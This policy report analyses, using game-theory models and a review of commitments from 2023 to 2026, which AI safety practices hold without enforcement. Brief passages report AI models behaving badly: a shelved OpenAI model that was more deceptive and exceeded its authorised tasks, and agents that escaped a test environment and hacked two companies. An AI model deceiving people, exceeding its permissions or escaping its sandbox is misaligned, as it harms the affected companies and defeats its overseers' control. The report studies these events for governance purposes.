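The second row shows a weak rule that applies only to the adapting company. The developer can stop spending on safety because it knows the other company must make up the difference. The product ends up less safe than with no rule. In one of the paper's examples, with one developer and three adapting companies, such a rule reduced safety for two of the three.

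In the last row, a stricter rule for both companies doubles safety and raises their profits. Without the rule, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue, so it does too little, and neither would add 2 units of safety on its own. Laufer and colleagues describe such a rule as a commitment device. The gains depend on customers paying more for safer products and on the regulator setting sensible safety levels.

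A company may therefore sincerely support a rule that it would stop following once the rule ended. If the government repealed the rule in the last row, both companies would go back to adding 1 unit each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape its wording. Their support is evidence that they would prefer everyone to be able to slow down, but not that they would stay slow without enforcement, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma have the most to gain from a rule that binds them all.

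### When the prize grows

The same companies can be in a coordination game over one practice and a prisoner's dilemma over another. Which game they are in depends on how much time the practice takes, how much of the danger falls on the company that skips it, and how much a head start is worth, which can change quickly.

In Han and colleagues' race model, the size of the final prize can determine whether developers face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers race for 100 rounds, sharing a market worth 4 points a round. Safety costs each of them 1 point a round, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and always cutting corners carries a 60 per cent risk of losing everything. If the prize is below 40 points, or ten rounds of total sales, a developer with a safe rival earns less on average by always cutting corners than by staying safe. The developers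 then face a coordination problem, and a temporary rule could establish a lasting norm. If the prize is above 40 points, cutting corners earns more, even though the risk and the cost of safety are the same. The developers then face a prisoner's dilemma, and the norm would collapse without enforcement.

If constant corner-cutting carried more than a 67 per cent chance of ruin, no prize would be large enough to make it worthwhile against a safe rival. Legal liability could also make corner-cutting less attractive, because a company would lose more when its product caused harm. The prize might also stay modest. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line, in which case current sales would continue to matter.

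The petition's signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could turn a lead of a few weeks into a much larger one. The six developers might then keep auditing their routine releases without any enforcement, but skip the audit for the first model that could automate their research.

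## What has become of AI developers' safety commitments so far?

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023. By December 2026 they had kept some, weakened others and dropped at least one. Governments prompted most of these promises, but the US government stopped pressing for them when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), his administration spent its first year dismantling earlier safety efforts and changed course in the spring of 2026. This period is the closest the industry has come to the experiments in which researchers removed an incentive, although lawmakers in Europe and California were writing their own rules at the time.

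### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave ("red-teaming")
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft
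- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said that they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, which a company passed only if it had published evidence of compliance. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores average 17.) A company that scored zero may still have good security, since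 it may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69 per cent for compliance, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, some of the compliance would have happened without the promises.

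The study can't show whether the promises lasted after the push for them ended, because its evidence stops on 31 December 2024, three weeks before the change of US president.

The second round came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

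Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, and the other six had published neither a framework nor related documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their promise to publish a framework. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking it.

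### Publishing spread, but the contents weakened

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Developers also began publishing a *system card* or model card with each major release, describing the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its known risks.

Three leading developers broke that habit within a few months in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. In the auditing game, two lapses close together can be enough to end the norm, but all three companies went back to publishing cards with later models.

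The most likely reason is that a system card takes little extra work. Most of it reports tests that the developer has already run, and writing it doesn't have to delay a launch by much. A developer that stops publishing system cards saves little and attracts criticism, so the practice can survive a few lapses. An external audit that delays a release would be harder to sustain.

The companies have done less well on the frameworks' contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the scores are low not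 only because some criteria are impossible to meet.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some of their promises without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment, and its framework said only that xAI "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous level of capability, but the next version of its framework referred only to a substantial acceleration. The researchers caution that a company's internal practice can improve while its public document gets vaguer, or the reverse.

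A developer can follow the norm of publishing a safety framework while promising less and less in it. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, but checking how much it promises takes a detailed study, such as one with 780 separate scores.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The third version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment and instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

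Anthropic mainly argued that a careful company that pauses alone lets careless ones move ahead. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said more bluntly, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

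Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its principles when they became burdensome. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision. The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

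Anthropic's argument fits both the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma, because in either game a developer loses by being careful alone. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do was therefore never an equilibrium, so its end is little evidence about whether a joint promise would last. Five months later, Anthropic's chief executive signed the petition for tools to slow AI development, which is at least consistent with wanting a pause that binds everyone.

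All twenty Seoul signatories, including Anthropic, had promised to stop if they couldn't control the risks. But most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined leave pausing to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider", so no developer had much reason to expect its rivals to stop. The critics also have a point, because when the company best known for its promise to pause withdraws it, the others have even less reason to believe such promises.

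The pledge lasted 29 months, but Anthropic never announced a pause under it. Nobody knows whether the company would have kept it if that had required a major sacrifice.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Even before February 2026, some frameworks allowed a developer to do less if its competitors did less. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had already created a similar risk, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Meta's safeguards apply only if its model would "uniquely" make some catastrophe possible.

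There is a reasonable case for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer may also be more willing to make a promise if it can withdraw when others cheat. In the coordination game, such a clause only states what each developer would do anyway.

The most sensitive clause can determine whether every developer may stop. Suppose each of the six developers in the auditing example may stop once two rivals have stopped. One lapse then has no effect on the others. But if one developer's clause applies after a single lapse, that developer stops as soon as any rival does. The other four have now seen two rivals stop, so they may stop as well.

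Comparing risks with competitors' models can also lower the standard gradually. Suppose each of six developers accepts a model if it is at most 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If they take turns releasing the riskiest model this rule allows, the accepted level of risk rises by 77 per cent in a single round. None of the clauses that Stelling and colleagues quote requires a company to restore its safeguards when its rivals improve.

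### OpenAI holds back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned release without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

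OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Accepting this delay counts against the view that competition always overrides safety.

But OpenAI may have had enough reasons of its own to hold the model back. Customers don't want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI was also facing a class-action lawsuit after one of its models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If launching a misbehaving model is bad for the company that launches it, then holding it back is the better choice whatever rivals do, and no norm is needed.

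Shelving the flawed model also delayed OpenAI by only a few weeks, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Such a delay is much easier to accept than stopping development for as long as a safety problem remains unsolved, which is what Anthropic had promised. The two companies' decisions therefore don't contradict each other.

### The White House accord

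The day after the news about OpenAI's model, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

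1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
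4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

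Companies can police one another only if they can see what the others do. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals may never learn the findings. The external auditor also assesses the company's controls in general, rather than every new model before release, as in the auditing example. A company could therefore honour the accord and still launch a model that no outsider had examined.

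The accord adds more to some companies' commitments than to others'. The table gives Stelling and colleagues' scores for how firmly five signatories' frameworks already committed them to similar arrangements in 2025.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
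| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Anthropic had already promised an outside review about once a year, though only of whether it followed its own procedures. If it still has an external auditor in 2030, the accord may not be the main reason. Continued audits at Google, xAI or Meta would be stronger evidence that the accord had a lasting effect, because those companies had promised little before it.

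The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan, the companies agreed on a timetable with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

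In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. The deadlines give all the companies a common start, as Sweden's drivers had when the country switched to driving on the right in 1967. But they concern hiring and holding meetings, so a company could meet all of them before an auditor had found a problem.

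Opinions of the accord differ mainly on whether self-regulation can work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the harm.

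### A standards body and a set of principles

Two weeks before the accord, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that such a body test the most powerful systems before release, with the industry paying most of the cost. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow the industry to set one up. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading US labs of using safety as a pretext to form a "cartel".

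The model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with the same powers would enforce norms permanently, much like the nuclear industry's INPO, which has a regulator behind it. Without compulsory membership, it could be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care in its early years.

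The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are much less demanding. King Charles brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then helped them draft the ten principles. These call for AI that serves people and the environment, for caution with the most advanced systems, and for human accountability. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It describes the companies as contributors, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories.

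The Dumfries principles can't easily become a safety norm in the sense used here, because it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken a principle such as fairness or prudence. They may still help a little with expectations. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, helped draft the principles.

### What the law already requires

Several practices that began as promises now have legal backing. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their framework.

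In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

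| Practice | Voluntary promise | Legal backing by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Having a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California requires large developers to publish one; the EU code requires signatories to submit one |
| Reporting on a new model | White House, 2023 | California requires a report at release |
| Testing by outsiders | White House, 2023 | The EU code requires it in many cases; California only requires developers to disclose how far they used it |
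| External audit of controls | White House accord, 2026 | California has no such duty; the EU code leaves it largely to the company's judgement |
| Not proceeding if risks are too high | Seoul, 2024 | Signatories of the EU code must judge the risks acceptable first, but by criteria they set themselves |

Only conduct that goes beyond the legal requirements in the right-hand column is clearly voluntary. A large developer that publishes a framework today is obeying Californian law, even if it published its first one years before the law existed. The accord's external audits are the best example of a practice that US companies have taken on though no law requires it.

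A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's $1 million maximum for a single violation. If California's law were the only one, such a company's continued publishing would suggest that it had very little to gain by stopping. Because the EU's fines also apply, its continued publishing is much weaker evidence of that.

### Why good conduct under threat proves little

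The prospect of a law can also restrain companies. In May 2026, sources at leading AI companies told Axios that the labs recognised the need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". In June, Trump asked developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, which was also voluntary, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The task force behind the accord has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It has nevertheless told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

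The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report shows how such a threat could work. A developer whose rival audits gets 4 points by auditing and 5 by skipping. Suppose a strict new law would lower its payoff by 10 points, and openly skipping an audit makes the law 15 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is 1.5 points, so skipping is worth 3.5 and the developer audits. The company can truthfully call its audits voluntary, because no law exists. But if the political mood changes and skipping makes the law only 5 percentage points more likely, skipping is worth 4.5 and the developer stops auditing.

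As with a fine, developers would comply while the threat lasted whether or not they were in a coordination game, so compliance with the accord in 2027 will not show which game they are in. Lawsuits make this even harder to tell, because the prospect of paying damages may keep a company careful after politicians lose interest, and its caution would then depend on enforcement by the courts.

The period from January to August 2025 comes closest to testing whether the commitments hold without enforcement. The US government had stopped pressing companies, SB 53 was still a bill, and the EU's duties had not begun. Several companies published their first frameworks in that period, as they had promised in Seoul, and the practice of publishing system cards continued despite lapses at Google, OpenAI and xAI. This is mildly encouraging for practices that take little effort, but the companies already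 knew that the EU's duties would begin in August. A developer that stopped testing and documenting its models in May would soon have had to do the same work for European regulators, so it had little to gain by stopping.

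## Which safety practices need permanent enforcement?

The three developers that released models without system cards in 2025 soon went back to publishing them, probably because a card costs little to produce. A more expensive practice may last only as long as someone penalizes developers for dropping it.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the auditing example, as shown earlier, a developer will keep auditing only if the government offers a subsidy of at least 2 − p points or imposes an equally large fine, where p is the share of rivals that audit. Even when all rivals audit, the required subsidy or fine is still 1 point, no matter how long everyone has complied, so the government can never withdraw it.

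A fine of exactly 1 point would be too small if even one developer lapsed, because each of the others would then have only four auditing rivals out of five and would need a fine of 1.2 points to keep auditing. A fine of 1.5 points would keep the others auditing even if two developers lapsed at once.

These are expected fines, so a government that catches only one in four skipped audits has to charge four times as much. If a point is worth $10 million, a $1 million fine, California's maximum, would be too small even if the government caught every offender. A permanent subsidy of 1 point would also work, but the government would have to pay it to all six developers in every round, whereas nobody pays a fine when everybody complies.

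### Can developers punish one another?

The calculation above treats each release on its own, but the same companies compete repeatedly. If a developer skips an audit, its rivals may skip their next ones, and that prospect could keep it doing audits without any government enforcement. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) credits Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin with showing, roughly, that cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma if players care enough about the future and can see everything the others do. However, everyone skipping audits forever is always an equilibrium too.

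Suppose each developer audits until it learns that another has skipped, and then never audits again. Let T be the payoff from cheating while the others comply, R the payoff when all comply, and P the payoff when none do. A cheat gets T for the d periods before the others find out, and P from then on. Cheating does not pay if

δᵈ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δ is the weight on the future. With a δ of 0.9, a point at the next release is worth 0.9 points now. It is below 1 because companies prefer to have money sooner, and because the competition might be over before the next release.

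The auditing example has T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2. The last column of the table assumes that developers release a model every three months and discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. Auditing would still hold if the chance of the competition ending before the next release were no higher than the figure in that column.

| Payoff from cheating | Periods before detection | Minimum δ | Highest tolerable chance of an ending |
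|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.6% |

(*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) derives the same condition for a delay of two periods.)

For ordinary releases, these conditions look easy to meet. But giving up audits forever is drastic, and a single honest mistake would trigger it. A milder rule would have everyone skip audits for one round and then resume. A developer who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, so this works if δ is at least 0.5. If cheating is worth 20 points, the developer gains 16, and the punishment has to last at least eight rounds. In either case, developers would be punishing an unaudited release with more unaudited releases, which would expose the public to extra risk that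 a fine would avoid.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that continuously choose how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can keep to the pace of safety research without a government if both would earn at least as much by holding back together as by racing together. Each then holds back because it knows that the other will race if it does. If the risk of disaster is too low, racing together is more profitable, so the threat of a race doesn't restrain them. Since the firms weigh only their own lost profits, a risk too low to restrain them could still be far too high for everyone else.

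### Secrecy, decisive leads and last rounds

A developer can work on a model for months before outsiders know about it. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, firms still race at low risk and can still hold back at high risk, however long the lag is. At intermediate risk, restraint may last only if the lag is short, because a firm that races in secret builds up a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. Raising the risk of disaster from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest lag that still allows restraint about seven times as long, using the growth and discount rates from one of their examples and assuming the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag.

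Secrecy is even more damaging in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop before the risk outweighs the profit from continuing. If detection is too slow, neither may want to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. A firm that strongly suspects its rival would never stop also keeps racing. Faster detection does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

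A decisive lead makes retaliation ineffective in a different way. It raises the payoff from cheating, as in the table rows where T is 20, and may leave rivals no later round in which to respond. This is why short races for one big prize had such bad outcomes in the race models.

Retaliation also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a developer for skipping its final audit, so every developer skips it. Skipping the audit before that puts no future cooperation at risk, so they skip it too, and so on back to the present. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this argument, which game theorists call backward induction. People often cooperate until shortly before a known end, and AI developers have no agreed last release. But the first model that can automate AI research might look like a last release. A company that is running out of money may also expect few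 more releases. If a start-up has a 50% chance of surviving until each next release, its δ is at most 0.5. According to the table, it would keep auditing if rivals responded at the next release, but not if they took two releases to respond.

Players who retaliate may not start out safe. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of their race experiment that includes players who copy their rival's last move. In the model's standard version, these players did best when the maximum risk of a setback was 60 or 90 per cent. The most successful ones opened with a safe move when that risk was 90 per cent, but with an unsafe move when it was 60 per cent.

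### A test of four questions

These results suggest four questions to ask about any safety practice:

1. Would a developer gain by being the only one to stop?
2. Could the others see that it had stopped?
3. Could they respond in time?
4. Could a single breach do irreversible harm?

If no developer would gain by dropping a safety practice while the others kept it, the practice is self-sustaining and enforcement can end. If a developer would gain, the developers may still hold one another to the practice, as long as they can see a breach and respond before the developer benefits from it. Otherwise someone has to keep enforcing the practice.

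The time available to respond to a breach can shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two rival countries, one of which is six months behind. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the other's technology. Both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so the lagging country would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

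The formula for δ counts only the developers' own payoffs, so it leaves out irreversible harm. That harm matters because retaliation and fines come after the breach. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove a country's incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, more than four times what either country would be willing to pay for. (The payoffs are invented, so the proportions matter more than the exact figures.) Where one breach could be catastrophic, a government therefore needs checks that prevent breaches, even if most companies have no wish to cheat.

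The table applies the test to eight practices. E marks an answer with some evidence from what companies have said, done or signed. J marks a judgement, which may draw on mathematical models. Every answer in the last column is a judgement.

| Practice | Gain from stopping alone? | Can others see it? | Can they respond in time? | Irreversible harm from one breach? | Permanent enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
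| Shared evaluation formats | Hardly any (J) | Yes (J) | Yes (J) | No (J) | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes (J) | Only if the incident affects outsiders (J) | Often not (J) | Sometimes (J) | Yes |
| System cards | Little (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (J) | No (J) | Not to get them published |
| External audits | Yes, if they delay a launch (J) | Not how thorough they are (E) | Usually (J) | Rarely (J) | Probably, at least of quality |
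| Security of model weights | Some (J) | No (E) | No (J) | Yes (J) | Yes |
| Spending on safety tests | Yes (J) | No (J) | No (J) | Sometimes (J) | Yes |
| Release delays | Little for a few weeks, much for an open-ended pause (E) | Partly (J) | Not if the lead is decisive (J) | Sometimes (J) | For long delays |
| Limits on training | Yes (E) | No (E) | Less and less (J) | Possibly (J) | Yes |

Of these practices, shared evaluation formats are the most like the USB standard. A developer that reported test results in its own format would save little, and customers would find its models harder to compare with others. This is only an analogy, so the whole row in the table is judgement.

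Developers may be less willing to report incidents than their public disclosures suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios reported. But the hacked companies could have made this public themselves. A developer has more reason to keep quiet about an incident that stayed inside its own systems, since reporting it invites bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. If it does keep quiet, rivals lose the chance to fix the same weakness in their own models.

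Developers might keep hiring external auditors without being pressured to, but choose undemanding ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the White House accord does not require companies to publish audit results. Companies could therefore all follow the norm while the audits got easier, much as chemical companies could belong to Responsible Care without improving. A government might need to check only the auditors, which is less work than checking every model.

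A developer has its own reasons to protect its model weights, because a thief would get an expensive product for nothing. But it wouldn't bear all the harm a thief could do with the model, so it will probably spend too little on security. Wang and colleagues found that most companies publish little about their security, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is spending enough. Once someone has copied the weights, nobody can get every copy back.

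Spending on safety tests is just as hard to see, and developers may partly offset the benefit of a requirement to spend more by speeding up capability research. Gan models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule also set the pace of research, that probability would be 4 per cent. The initial 75 per cent probability comes from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, but labs also respond by racing faster in other versions of the model.

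Short release delays and open-ended pauses belong in separate categories. OpenAI accepted a delay of a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In the same model, one lab slowing down alone would achieve 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three labs.

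Limits on training do worst on the test. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men seem to prefer joint restraint to a race, but Amodei at least doesn't expect restraint to last without enforcement. Outsiders also can't count on knowing what a company has trained. They learned in April 2026 that Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos model could find long-hidden security flaws because Anthropic revealed it, Axios reported.

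Gan describes one way to remove the temptation to race without limiting training directly. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. But a lab would gain by keeping its best findings to itself, so someone would have to enforce publication instead of limits on training. Foreign rivals could also read the findings.

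### The factories that went back to CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is one of the most successful international agreements. Under it, countries phased out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for nearly all uses by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decline of CFC-11 in the air slowed by about half after 2012. Scientists had expected the amount to fall steadily as leaks from old foam dwindled. The paper estimated that emissions had instead risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. At an observatory in Hawaii, air that carried other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia had begun to carry extra CFC-11 too, which suggested that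 the new emissions came from that region. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise. The most likely explanation for the rest was that someone was secretly making CFC-11 again.

Eastern China accounted for around 60 per cent of the rise in CFC-11 emissions, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The Chinese government carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. They think enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the reason.

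The foam makers presumably gained by using the banned gas, since they had little other reason to buy it. Governments took years to respond because the evidence became public only in 2018. Montzka and colleagues estimate that by 2020 the illegal production had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the stock held in foam and other products. That gas will leak out for years. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, so factory inspections alone might never have revealed the scale of the problem.

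The treaty did not collapse. Even at their new level, emissions were about a fifth of their late-1980s peak, and much of this came from old products. But the episode shows that the temptation to cheat remained after decades of cooperation and almost perfect reported compliance. It does not show what would happen if every government stopped enforcing the ban.

Measurements remain necessary. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. The treaty had also phased out this chemical for uses that release it into the air, but factories may legally use it as a raw material, so these emissions don't prove that anyone broke the rules. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* concludes from the unexpected CFC emissions that scientists need to keep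 comparing reported figures with atmospheric measurements.

Outsiders could detect factory emissions by measuring the atmosphere, and no factory could falsify that record. Most AI safety practices leave no comparable record, so outsiders have no similar way to detect that a developer has halved its testing budget.

### The case against permanent enforcement

Inspectors cost money every year, even when they find no violations. In Gan's model of a pause, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make an agreement impossible. Paperwork and inspections also take up company time that could go into safety research.

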